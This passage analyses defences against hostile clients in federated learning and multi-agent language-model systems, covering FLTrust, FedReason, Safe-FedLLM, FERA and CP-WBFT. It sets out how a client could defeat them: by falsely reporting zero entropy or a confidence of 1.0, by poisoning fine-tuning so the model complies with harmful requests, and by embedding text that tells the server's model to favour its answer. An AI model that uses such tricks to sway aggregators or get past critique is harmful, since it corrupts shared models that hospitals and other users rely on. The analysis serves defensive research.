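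Suppose the server's own update in the example is (1.0, 0.2). Client C's similarity to it is above 0.999. Client E's is negative, since 1.0 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −90, so the server ignores E. In principle, this method can work even when most clients are hostile, because the comparison does not depend on a majority. Its main weakness is that the server needs suitable data of its own. A federation of hospitals, for example, would have to find labelled notes that the server may lawfully hold and that resemble the clients' notes reasonably well.

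In tests by Kirilenko and colleagues, FLTrust scored 76.4% under the ALIE attack, better than the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. But it let one of the two backdoors through 73% of the time. An update can point in roughly the right direction overall and still contain a harmful component.

### FedReason: a language model that writes the rule

Each of these rules assumes a particular kind of problem, and a server's operator may not know which kind is present. *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) has a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the clients' updates and write the aggregation rule. Every ten rounds, the server calls Claude, which analyses the updates by running code on the server and can also test a few candidate models there on 500 labelled images. Claude then submits a short Python program, which the server runs until the next call. If the program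 fails or produces an invalid result, the server uses FedAvg instead.

The study consisted of 168 training runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including runs of 14 other methods. In the attack runs, three of ten clients were hostile. Some flipped the sign of their updates and tripled them, while others trained honestly but on wrong labels. If all three flip and triple their updates, and all ten clients would otherwise have sent the same update U, the average is 0.7U − 0.3 × 3U = −0.2U, so each round moves the model backwards. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

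| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| FedReason | 87.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

Under sign flipping, FedAvg did no better than guessing among ten classes. The median reached 57.2% accuracy, which is much better but still poor. If hostile clients are a minority, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the honest values, but that range can be wide, and combining values from within it may not produce a good model. With wrong labels, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all did worse than FedAvg.

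FedReason excluded all three sign-flipping clients from the first round onward in both runs and never excluded an honest client. In one run, a standard summary had flagged all seven honest clients as suspicious because it compared each client with the average of the others, which the three tripled updates dominated. The model detected that three updates were about three times the usual length and pointed in similar directions, away from the other seven. It switched to a comparison that large updates could not distort. The clients with wrong labels took longer to find. In one run the program excluded them all from round 11 onward, and in the other it readmitted them at round 20 before excluding them permanently.

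FLTrust was still more accurate in all four attack comparisons, by about one point on average. FedReason's advantages are that the server trains nothing and that a 60-round run cost only $0.79 in model fees. However, the model provider sees statistics from which it could infer what classes each client holds, and the model's notes regularly included such inferences.

Some of the model's inferences were wrong. In a run without hostile clients, training had sharply lowered two clients' scores for one class. The model classified this as poisoning and excluded both clients in 36 of 40 rounds. Neither client had any images of that class, and honest training without examples of a class also lowers its score. The mistake did not show in the results on the test images because only the full-size model was tested, and the harm fell on a smaller version that some clients used. That version finished at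 53.8%, against 79.1% in the other run.

The model also depended heavily on the 500 labelled images. Without them, accuracy in one setting fell from 73.8% to 38.8%, because the model adopted a harmful weighting from an example in its instructions and could not detect the harm. None of the attackers adapted to the system, so the results do not show how it would handle clients that know what it checks for.

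### Hostile clients in language-model fine-tuning

Attacks on a language model can leave its general ability intact. Tao, Tian and colleagues (*Safe-FedLLM*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with ten clients and varied how many trained on material that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. When all ten clients were honest, the merged model passed a rule-based safety check on 90.8% of harmful requests. With two hostile clients, it passed on 60.8%, and with three, on 51.7%. Its score on ordinary conversation did not fall, so testing only general quality would not have revealed the attack.

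Robust aggregation rules helped little. With three hostile clients, Multi-Krum raised the safety score from 51.7% to 60.2%, and the trimmed mean left it almost unchanged at 51.5%. When the honest clients trained on a different set of conversations, Multi-Krum did slightly worse than FedAvg. One reason may be that only three of the ten clients took part in each round, so there was about an 18% chance (22 in 120) that hostile clients made up the majority in a round.

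Tao and colleagues' own defence is a small classifier that examines the changes in each client's adapter. They trained it beforehand on labelled examples of honest and malicious fine-tuning. In the same setting, it raised the safety score to between 84% and 92%, depending on the version. But the examples came from the same datasets as the attacks, so the test does not show whether the classifier would detect other kinds of harmful training. The defence also requires clients to start from the same random adapter used to train the classifier, and a classifier trained for one base model may not work on another.

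### Honest clients with unusual data

The two clients that FedReason wrongly excluded illustrate a general problem with robust rules, which limit the influence of updates that differ from the rest. A client's update can differ because its data do. Suppose one parameter matters mainly for newborns' doses. Four general hospitals have no newborns in their data and send 0 for it, and a neonatal unit sends 0.8. Taking the mean gives 0.16, so the shared model learns a little from the unit, but taking the median gives 0, so the model learns nothing from the only client with relevant data. That would be the right result if the 0.8 had come from an attacker.

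Kirilenko and colleagues point out that the same disagreement can have different causes and call for different treatment. A rule against hostile clients can greatly reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. In the FedReason experiments without an attack, Krum's accuracy was 34 points below FedAvg's because it kept one client's update in each round and discarded the other nine.

Other signals have the same problem. WinFLoRA's estimate counts anything outside the shared directions as noise, which could include what a client has learned from rare cases. FLTrust might give the neonatal unit no weight if all the server's clean notes came from adult wards. The FoolsGold rule instead looks for clients whose updates are too similar over many rounds, on the theory that attackers work together. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph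 Message Passing*, fine-tuning language models with five honest and two hostile clients. FoolsGold suppressed both hostile clients but also reduced one honest client's weight to about zero in most rounds. In the same test, Multi-Krum and FLTrust still gave the hostile clients substantial weight in some rounds.

It may be impossible to tell a client's intent from its update. *FedDetox* (2026) addresses clients that unknowingly hold toxic text. Training on that text could produce much the same update as a deliberate attack. The system therefore filters individual examples on the client's device, so the rest of the client's data can still be used. However, a hostile client could presumably skip the filter.

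UWA handles unusual data better in one respect, because its weights vary by question. An honest neonatal unit could get a high weight on questions about newborns and a low one on questions about adults, whereas Krum and FLTrust score each client's update as a whole. However, UWA relies on clients to report accurately where they are competent.

### Why written reasoning has no direct median

When clients send reasoning traces, the server cannot take a median, because a median needs values that the server can line up and sort. Updates meet this condition when all the clients start from the same model, since the thousandth number in each update then refers to the same parameter. Traces differ in length and approach. One may begin with the patient's kidney function and another with how the liver breaks down the drug. Even if the traces had the same number of steps, the server would have no meaningful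 way to sort those steps, and picking the middle word at each position would produce gibberish.

The server could split the traces into claims and take a majority vote on each, which is the median of yes-or-no values. But the majority verdicts may contradict one another. Suppose three hospitals agree that a patient should avoid an antibiotic if two things are true: it slows the breakdown of her blood thinner, and her dose is high enough for that to matter.

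| | Slows the breakdown | Dose is high enough | Avoid the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each hospital reasons consistently, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is known as the discursive dilemma. It matters because changing one step in an argument can reverse the conclusion. A coordinate-wise median of updates can also produce a combination that no client sent, but the combination often still works because small changes to a model's parameters usually change its behaviour only a little.

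Krum is probably the closest workable analogue. A language model can turn each trace into a vector that represents its content, and the server can keep the trace whose vector is nearest to the others. This method at least returns an argument that some client actually wrote. But nearness depends largely on subject and wording, so two traces that differ only by the word "not" may have very similar vectors. A hostile client could copy the style of a typical answer and change the one step that matters. The server can still check whether the texts agree with one another, but finding the altered step requires reading the arguments and assessing whether each step is right.

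## FERA: weighting by entropy and criticising answers against one another

In FERA, the server's language model reads the clients' reasoning and looks for faulty steps. Wang and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and COLM, a conference on language models, accepted the paper in July. The server has questions to answer, and the clients have private worked examples. They exchange text over several rounds without training any model, and the server gives more weight to clients whose models had low token entropy.

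Earlier systems used parts of this design. Liu, Pang and Fan (2023), in *Federated Prompting and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Improving LLMs Answering*, studied users who ask one cloud model the same question in different words. The wording can change the answer. When asked how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, the model answered 288 for one wording and 312 for another. The right answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Their system therefore returns the most common answer across several wordings, which improved accuracy by 17.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

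The system also reuses these majority answers as worked examples when someone asks a similar question with different numbers. Nobody has checked these examples and some are wrong, so the prompt includes a warning that they may contain errors. Liu and colleagues found that the warning improved performance by about 2%. FERA also feeds its own unchecked answers back into later prompts, so those prompts could contain errors too.

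FERA builds directly on Fed-ICL, which *Federated In-Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents. The two research teams largely overlap. In-context learning means putting worked examples in a model's prompt, which can improve its answers without changing its parameters. In Fed-ICL, the clients and the server refine their answers together over several rounds without ever sending parameters. FERA keeps this loop and adds the entropy weights and the critique.

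### One round

At the start of a round, the server has a set of questions and its current reasoning trace for each. The round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the questions and traces to the clients.
2. Each client uses the traces as worked examples to improve the reasoning in its own private demonstrations.
3. Each client's model answers the server's questions with the help of these demonstrations. The client returns a trace, a final answer and an entropy score for each question.
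4. The server groups the traces by final answer, and its language model summarises the reasoning in each group.
5. The model criticises each trace against the summaries of the groups that reached other answers, and revises the trace where it finds unsupported steps.
6. The model merges the results into one trace and one answer, giving more weight to clients with lower entropy. The server sends the merged trace to the clients in the next round.

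Wang and colleagues call the server's part of this (steps 4 to 6) Uncertainty-Aware Self-Critique Aggregation, or UA-SCA.

A prompt has room for only some of the available examples. FERA chooses them by maximal marginal relevance, which favours examples that resemble the question but not the examples already chosen. It measures resemblance by the cosine similarity between vectors representing the texts. Suppose three examples have similarities to the question of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. The method picks the first. The second nearly duplicates the first, with a similarity of 0.95 to it, while the third has a similarity of only 0.30. A version that subtracts this overlap from the similarity to the question scores the second at −0.07 and the third at 0.40, so it picks the third next.

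Clients keep their records but send out traces, which may contain details from private examples. The paper's leakage audit used named-entity recognition, software that finds items such as names and places in text. Reviewers objected that this would miss less explicit leaks, such as a memorised fact or a private example that someone could reconstruct. Wang and colleagues agreed, and described FERA's privacy as "data-local", with no formal guarantee. They suggested that clients could remove sensitive content from traces before sending them. This might weaken FERA's critique of answers, since judging whether a step is right can depend on the details of the case.

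### Turning entropy into weights

FERA normalises its weights separately for each question, so a client's weight depends on how its entropy compares with the other clients' entropies on that question. A softmax, which UWA also uses, is the standard rule of this kind:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\beta H_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta H_j}}$$

Here H_i is client i's average token entropy on the question. The setting β works like τ in UWA, so a larger β gives more of the weight to the client with the lowest entropy.

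*VecCISC* (2026) also uses a softmax to weight votes. Its softmax takes confidence scores that a separate critic model assigns after reading the question, the trace and the answer, whereas FERA's takes a number supplied by the client.

### A confidently wrong client

Suppose the server asks three hospitals how often a premature newborn should get a certain antibiotic. The drug leaves the body through the kidneys, which work slowly in newborns, so the right answer is every 36 hours. A neonatal unit and a children's hospital both answer 36 hours. A hospital that treats only adults answers 8 hours, the usual adult interval. Its model has processed hundreds of notes with that interval, so its answer has very low entropy. The table shows the softmax weights for two values of β.

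| Client | Answer | Entropy | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal unit | 36 hours | 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.171 |
| Children's hospital | 36 hours | 0.60 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| Adult hospital | 8 hours | 0.10 | 0.426 | 0.766 |

If the server only added up the weights, the right answer would win by 0.574 to 0.426 with β = 1 and lose by 0.234 to 0.766 with β = 5. Under either setting, the adult hospital gets more than the one-third weight it would have in an equal vote, so entropy weighting makes this error worse. How much worse depends on β, which the server's operator has to choose without knowing which clients are out of their field.

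The critique can correct the error. The server's model summarises the case for 36 hours (a newborn's kidneys clear the drug slowly, so doses must be further apart) and the case for 8 hours (this is the standard interval). It then checks the adult hospital's trace against the first summary. The trace gives the adult half-life of two hours and omits the patient's age, so the model can identify the half-life as an unsupported step and revise the trace. The other two traces are left unchanged after being checked against the case for 8 hours, because the standard interval doesn't account for a newborn's kidneys. In the next round, the adult hospital's model has the argument about kidneys in its prompt.

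This works only if some client disagrees and the server's model can recognise the better argument. If the neonatal unit and the children's hospital had not taken part, there would have been one group and no rival summary. When every client is wrong on the same item, as Kohli's nine models sometimes were, no group has the right answer. If two adult hospitals had opposed the neonatal unit, the server's model would have had to choose the minority answer over that of two clients that were more confident.

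A method outside federated systems gives some evidence that a model can do this. In *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), a model generates several reasoning traces for a question and lists the claims on which each answer depends. In a separate request, it tries to refute the claims without seeing the original traces or final answers. Each trace gets a weight based on the share of its claims that survive. On one problem, five of eight traces gave 4,193,821 and three gave 2,851. The majority was wrong, and the weighted vote chose 2,851. If the weight were the surviving share itself, five traces that each kept two of five claims would total 2.0, while three that kept all their claims would total 3.0.

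A checker that never sees the answers can't be influenced by how many traces agree, but it has to detect false claims using its own knowledge. FERA's critic sees the rival arguments, so another client can supply a fact the critic lacks. This is useful when clients have information that the server doesn't, which is the reason for having a federation. But a persuasive wrong argument can also lead the critic to revise a correct trace.

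### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used small open models for the clients, either Qwen3-4B or LLaMA-3.1-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for the server. They tested FERA on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and AQUA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The server had 70 questions each from GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, and five per category from MMLU-Pro.

FERA did better than federated training with FedAvg or Flora, the server's model working alone, and a debate method in which models revise their answers after reading one another's. It also needed much less computing than federated training, because the clients run their models without training them.

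The reviewers asked for a comparison with self-consistency, in which one model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate as many traces as FERA uses, without any clients. The table gives average accuracy, and the figures after ± match the standard deviation across runs.

| Benchmark | Self-consistency | FERA | FERA, 200 questions |
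|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.00% ± 3.86 | 95.14% ± 0.78 | 94.33% ± 0.76 |
| AQUA-RAT | 76.86% ± 2.93 | 84.29% ± 4.29 | 84.67% ± 1.15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.59% ± 2.40 | 63.85% ± 4.05 | 61.44% ± 1.67 |

The first two columns come from five runs, each with a different random seed and selection of questions. FERA's lead is about seven points on the two maths benchmarks and 20 on MMLU-Pro. With 70 questions, each one counts for 1.4 points, and FERA's accuracy on AQUA-RAT varied by about three questions from run to run. Even so, all three leads are more than three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

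The last column shows a rerun that Wang and colleagues added because reviewers thought the original sets were too small. The averages moved by less than 2.5 points, and the spread on AQUA-RAT and MMLU-Pro fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues describe the rerun as five runs too, but five runs of 200 questions would give averages in whole tenths of a point. The reported 94.33% and 84.67% fit three runs instead. The rerun covered only FERA, so it shows that FERA's accuracy is stable but does not retest its lead.

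### Where the gain comes from

A FERA server has several advantages over one that uses self-consistency. It draws on the clients' labelled examples, weights their answers by entropy, criticises their traces and repeats the process over several rounds. The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, suggest that the weighting and the critique both contribute. Accuracy also rose from round to round.

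One reviewer suspected that much of FERA's benefit came from the examples alone, since the clients held labelled questions from the same benchmarks the server was answering. Wang and colleagues pointed out that Fed-GT, a comparison method, also has access to task-specific information from the clients. FERA did better than Fed-GT on every benchmark, so this access can't account for the whole gain.

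Two reviewers thought that the server's model, GPT-4o-mini, might be responsible for most of FERA's gain, because it is stronger than the clients' models and writes the summaries, the critiques and the final answer. Wang and colleagues replied with the self-consistency comparison and with a test in which the clients also ran GPT-4o-mini. The comparison shows that FERA doesn't win only because it generates more traces. But self-consistency only counts final answers, whereas FERA's server can find and repair mistakes in the traces. A closer control would have the server's model generate all the traces itself and then summarise, criticise and merge them in the same way. Any lead FERA kept over this control would have to come from the clients. In accepting the paper, the conference noted that the server model's share of the gain was still not completely clear.

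A reviewer also objected to the name "self-critique", because clients write the traces but the server's model criticises them. Wang and colleagues replied that they meant a critique of each trace in light of competing ones, and promised to clarify the description. Because the server runs the critique, a client cannot skip it or claim to have found nothing wrong with its own work, although the server's model may be a poor judge of a field that only the client knows.

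### Clients with different data and models

FERA is meant for clients with different strengths, but for GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, Wang and colleagues split the examples evenly and at random, so all the clients had similar data. A reviewer pointed out that the gains on these benchmarks therefore can't come from combining knowledge of different fields. Wang and colleagues replied that these two benchmarks were meant to test clients with similar data, and that MMLU-Pro was the main test of differing expertise.

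The FERA paper divides the MMLU-Pro examples among clients in several ways, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares. One parameter controls how uneven the shares are. At a high value, the questions on each subject are split about evenly among the clients. At a low value, one client may get nearly all the law questions and another nearly all the physics questions.

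Even a very uneven division of examples among clients is a mild form of domain mismatch. A client without law examples still runs a model whose original training included legal text, and the reviewer noted that everything in these benchmarks is in the models' training data. A hospital's model may have been trained on nothing like the neonatal unit's private notes. Wang and colleagues answered that the hospitals were a motivating example and that FERA's lead over centralised methods shows that the benchmarks leave room for improvement. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how FERA performs when the other models lack a client's knowledge.

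The experiments also included clients with models of different sizes and clients that sampled at different temperatures. The raw entropies differed between clients, but FERA's accuracy stayed stable. Across these tests and over successive rounds, lower entropy was associated with higher accuracy. Other measures of uncertainty, including stated confidence and agreement between repeated samples, showed similar trends but required more computation.

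A reviewer asked whether entropies from such different clients are comparable. Wang and colleagues replied that they don't need to be, because FERA normalises the weights for each question and so relies only on how the clients' entropies compare on that question. Normalising removes one kind of distortion. If a hard question raises every client's entropy by 0.3, every term in a softmax changes by the same factor, so the weights stay the same.

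Weighting by entropy can't remove a distortion that affects only some clients. With β = 5, the two hospitals whose entropies of 0.61 and 0.43 differed only because of temperature would get weights of 0.29 and 0.71. The temperature settings affect which hospital has the lower entropy as well as the size of each entropy. The stable accuracy in the temperature test suggests that this did little harm on average, perhaps because the critique made up for poor weights.

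The most serious objection concerned clients like the adult hospital. FERA is mainly meant to handle answers that are confident but wrong because of domain mismatch, and the reviewer pointed out that such answers have low entropy by definition. Wang and colleagues agreed that entropy can fail in this way, but replied that FERA uses it only as a soft weight, never as a filter, and that the critique can expose weak reasoning where it disagrees with other traces.

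This reply relies on the critique to correct an error that the weighting has made worse. Average results do not show whether the critique usually succeeds. If low entropy goes with correct answers on most questions, weighting will raise average accuracy even if it does harm whenever a confident client is wrong. A direct test would compare FERA's accuracy with and without the weights on only the questions that the lowest-entropy client gets wrong.

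### What the convergence theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that the weighted aggregation converges, but for a much simpler model than the ones they tested. Attention lets a language model draw on other parts of its text as it processes each word, and a softmax ordinarily sets how much it draws on each part. The proof uses linear self-attention, which omits the softmax, and the task is linear regression, which fits a linear relation to noisy examples.

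A simple statistical example shows why weighting by uncertainty helps in such a setting. Suppose two clients estimate the same quantity. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. With equal weights, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. Weights inversely proportional to the variances, 0.8 and 0.2, reduce it to 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80.

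The advantage can disappear if a client is biased. Suppose the second client's estimates have a variance of only 0.25 but are 3 too high on average. The inverse-variance rule now gives this client a weight of 0.8, and the average squared error is (0.8 × 3)² + 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 1 = 5.96, compared with 2.56 under equal weights. Like the adult hospital, the biased client gives answers that are consistent but wrong.

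A reviewer also objected that the theorem supports uncertainty weighting but does not cover biased clients, nonlinear reasoning or critique by a language model. Wang and colleagues accepted this and described the theory as a way to study the weighting on its own. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about confidently wrong clients, and the only support for using a language model to critique answers is experimental.

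### A client that reports zero entropy

Another reviewer pointed out that clients report their own entropy, so a strategic client could manipulate it. Wang and colleagues replied that FERA assumes non-strategic clients. They do not claim that FERA is robust to adversarial clients or treat uncertainty as "a secure trustworthiness signal". They called manipulated scores an important limitation for real deployments and left the problem to future work.

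How much weight a client can gain by reporting a false entropy depends on the weighting rule. Suppose a hostile client replaces the adult hospital in the example. Its model's entropy is 0.90, but it reports 0. With β = 1, the false report raises its softmax weight from 0.250 to 0.451, which is still less than the other two clients' combined weight. With β = 5, its weight rises from 0.057 to 0.844. If the server instead weighted clients by 1/H, a report of 0 would make it divide by zero, and a report of 0.001 would give the client a weight of 0.996.

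A softmax does limit what one client can gain, because entropy can't be lower than 0. This is an improvement on the uncapped log-odds weights in the five-client vote, which let a single client outweigh any number of others. If n honest clients agree and each reports an entropy of h, a client that reports 0 outweighs them when

$$n\, e^{-\beta h} < 1$$

When h = 0.5, the liar outweighs one honest client if β = 1 and twelve combined if β = 5. When h = 1 and β = 5, it outweighs 148 combined. Lying therefore increases a client's relative weight most on hard questions, where honest clients report high entropy and accurate weighting matters most.

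Normalising the weights for each question gives no protection, since a report of 0 ranks first whatever the other clients report. The server can't treat 0 as proof of a lie either, because an honest client that runs its model at a very low temperature could also report almost 0.

In FERA these weights do not decide the answer alone, because the server's model also reads every trace, however confident the client claims to be. If a hostile client sends a wrong answer with a visible gap in the reasoning, the model can find the gap by comparing the trace with a rival group's summary. Wang and colleagues designed this critique to reduce the influence of confident traces with weak support. It makes an attack harder because the client has to write a convincing argument as well as a false number.

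The critique can't detect a false entropy value sent with a good answer. If the self-interested hospital that earns money for its weight sends a sound trace and falsely reports an entropy of 0, the reasoning contains nothing to criticise. The server's answer may also be right, so accuracy figures would not reveal the false report.

The critique is also not a reliable defence against a client that writes its trace to get past it. Such a client could leave out the step that reveals the error, or include text that instructs the server's model to favour its answer. If the server accepts the result, it sends the false trace to every client in the next round as a worked example. Honest clients may then repeat the error, and the server would count their agreement as support for it.

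A hostile client could also invent evidence, for example by claiming that 40 newborns in its records received the antibiotic every 8 hours without harm. The server can't see those records, and the other hospitals' arguments about kidneys make the claim doubtful but don't disprove it. If the server's model dismissed every such claim, it would also dismiss what the neonatal unit has learned from its own patients.

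## CP-WBFT: confidence-weighted agreement among seven agents

FERA supplements its confidence weights with a critique, while CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance) relies on confidence alone to choose an answer. Its language-model agents act as clients but send their answers directly to one another, without a server. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CP-WBFT found the right answer with six of seven agents faulty. The classical theoretical limit for a group of seven is two faulty agents.

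### The one-third limit

A participant with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling different things to different participants. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains the limit through the example of several generals who surround a city and must decide by messenger whether to attack, though some of them may be traitors. All the loyal generals must follow the same plan, and if the commanding general is loyal, it must be the plan he ordered.

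Three generals can't guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. If the other lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant has to attack. He must therefore obey the commander whenever the two messages conflict, and so must the other lieutenant. But then a treacherous commander can order one to attack and the other to retreat, and both will obey.

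Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what orders they received, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each of the other two still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision. Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, which is why seven can cope with two. The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge.

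This guarantee concerns agreement, and a group can agree on a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They note that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and argue that neither choice would then be bad. That argument does not apply to a drug dose, since hospitals can be evenly split between a safe dose and a dangerous one.

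### A stated number and a probe

CP-WBFT has two versions that get confidence numbers from different sources. In the first, each agent receives a prompt for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. The prompt defines the scale, from "very uncertain" below 0.2 to "completely certain" above 0.8, and includes an instruction to self-assess honestly.

The confidence score has a different meaning on XSTest, a safety test that checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. On this test, agents are instructed to report how sure they are that they should answer the question. An agent could reasonably report 0.9 for a harmless question and still answer it poorly.

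The second version uses a linear probe. As the model writes its answer, one of its layers produces 4,096 activations for each token. Software averages these over the whole answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers and puts them on a common scale. If z is the resulting list of numbers, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

Zheng and colleagues learned the weights w and the constant b from answers they had labelled as right or wrong. They trained a separate probe for each model and task. The probes for the two models classified 85% and 84% of test answers correctly on the maths benchmark GSM8K, and 95% and 93% on XSTest. These figures are probably a little high, because Zheng and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose the layer and decide when to stop training.

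### Copying a neighbour, then averaging

The agents reach a decision in two stages. First, each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with, and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence:

$$\text{result} = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{|A_r|}\sum_{i \in A_r} c_i$$

Here A_r is the set of agents that hold answer r after the first stage. If two answers have the same average, the one with more supporters wins.

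The conference version of the paper, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with three agents. Two answer 1, with confidences of 0.40 and 0.60, and the third answers 2 with a confidence of 0.80. The average confidence is 0.50 for answer 1 and 0.80 for answer 2, so the group chooses 2.

An average does not reflect how many agents support an answer. If two agents reported 0.70 for "yes" and one reported 0.80 for "no", CP-WBFT would choose "no" because its average is higher. Weighting the votes by log-odds would give "yes" 1.69 and "no" 1.39, and "yes" is the better choice if the agents are calibrated and err independently.

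When agents make the same error, ignoring how many of them agree can help. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, nine carnival rides cost $36 in tickets or $30 with a bracelet, and the question is how much the bracelet saves. Six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656. A majority vote would choose 18, while CP-WBFT correctly chooses 6. The average confidence in 18 would still be 0.005 if 600 such agents gave that answer. The six wrong agents all run the same model, so their agreement adds almost no evidence.

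### Results in seven network layouts

Zheng and colleagues selected ten questions per task on which a strong model did well and a weaker one did badly. One of the seven agents ran the strong model and the other six ran the weaker one. In a complete graph, every agent is connected to every other, while in a star, all the others connect only to the agent at the centre. The table shows the agents' average accuracy before and after the procedure.

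| Layout | Stated confidence, GSM8K | Stated confidence, XSTest | Probe, each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 70.0% → 90.0% | 25.7% → 30.0% | 14.3% → 100% |
| Star, strong agent at centre | 61.4% → 100% | 21.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 100% |
| Random graph | 64.3% → 91.4% | 24.3% → 22.9% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Layered graph | 65.7% → 78.6% | 30.0% → 35.7% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
| Tree | 58.6% → 72.9% | 20.0% → 8.6% | 14.3% → 57.1% |
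| Chain | 70.0% → 81.4% | 31.4% → 31.4% | 14.3% → 42.9% |
| Star, weak agent at centre | 67.1% → 68.6% | 17.1% → 4.3% | 14.3% → 28.6% |

Stated confidence helped on GSM8K in every layout, but on XSTest it helped in some and hurt in others. In a pilot experiment, the same GPT models had answered the same questions and exchanged answers over several rounds without confidence weights. On the complete graph, their accuracy on XSTest rose from 27.1% to 74.3%, far above the 30.0% that CP-WBFT reached. On GSM8K, the pilot reached 81.4% and CP-WBFT 90.0%. On XSTest, the confidence number measures how sure a model is that a question is harmless, which gives little information about which response is best. This may explain much of the difference.

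With the probe, the group's final choice was right every time in all seven layouts. The lower figures in the table count individual agents, and they are consistent with a single round of copying. In a chain, the strong agent has at most two neighbours, so three of the seven agents (42.9%) end up with its answer. When a weak agent is at the centre of a star, only that agent can copy the strong one, so two of the seven (28.6%) end up with its answer.

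### Faulty agents that did not lie

None of the six weaker agents had instructions to deceive, although Zheng and colleagues call them malicious. In the stated-confidence tests, the strong agent ran GPT-4o-mini and the weaker ones ran GPT-3.5-turbo. In the probe tests, the corresponding models were LLaMA 3.1 and the older LLaMA 3, both with 8 billion parameters. The weaker agents got the same prompts as the strong one, including the request for an honest assessment. An appendix on "attack strategies" covers only where in the network to place the weaker agents. Zheng and colleagues write that the pairs of models "simulate natural performance variability". The tests therefore measure how CP-WBFT handles noisy clients.

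Some of these agents were not very weak. In the stated-confidence test on the complete graph, the agents started with an average accuracy of 70% on GSM8K. Even if the strong agent was always right, the other six must have averaged 65%, since (1 + 6 × 0.65)/7 = 0.70.

The probe tests used different questions. Average accuracy started at 14.3%, or one in seven, on every task and in every layout, as it would if the strong agent were always right and the others always wrong. For CommonsenseQA, a third task, a caption confirms that Zheng and colleagues picked questions that LLaMA 3.1 had answered correctly and LLaMA 3 had not. A majority vote would score zero on such questions. On the complete graph, the test only checks, ten times per task, whether the probe scores LLaMA 3.1's right answer higher than LLaMA 3's wrong one.

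Ten successes out of ten are weak evidence of near-perfect reliability. A method that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 attempts, even with randomly chosen questions. Zheng and colleagues also tested 15 agents, 14 of them faulty, and the probe version again always chose the right answer. But adding more copies of the weaker model barely changes the average confidence in its answer, so this test adds little evidence. The experiments also do not show that probes are better than stated confidence, because the two versions used different models and questions.

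The source of the confidence numbers also matters. In the stated-confidence version, each agent's own model produced its number. In the probe version, the experimenters ran all the models on their own machines and calculated the confidence from the activations, so no agent could change it.

Testing with weak models is partly defensible because Byzantine faults include honest mistakes, which may be more common than attacks. But tolerating Byzantine faults means coping with the worst behaviour, and here the faulty agents helped the method by showing low confidence when they were wrong. In the carnival example, CP-WBFT found the right answer because the wrong one came with a confidence of 0.005, whereas a hostile client would report a higher one.

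### One false report of 1.0

Suppose that, in the carnival example, six agents correctly answer 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and a single hostile agent answers 18 and reports a confidence of 1.0. On a complete graph, all six honest agents see a more confident neighbour and adopt its answer, so no agent still supports 6 by the second stage.

Skipping the first stage would not help, because the average for 18 would be 1.0 and the average for 6 would be 0.656. Even a thousand honest agents reporting 0.99 would lose. With the uncapped weights of the five-client vote, each additional honest client raises the confidence a liar has to claim. Under CP-WBFT, additional honest agents make no difference unless they also report 1.0. If all the honest agents reported 1.0, the averages would be equal and the right answer would win because it has more supporters.

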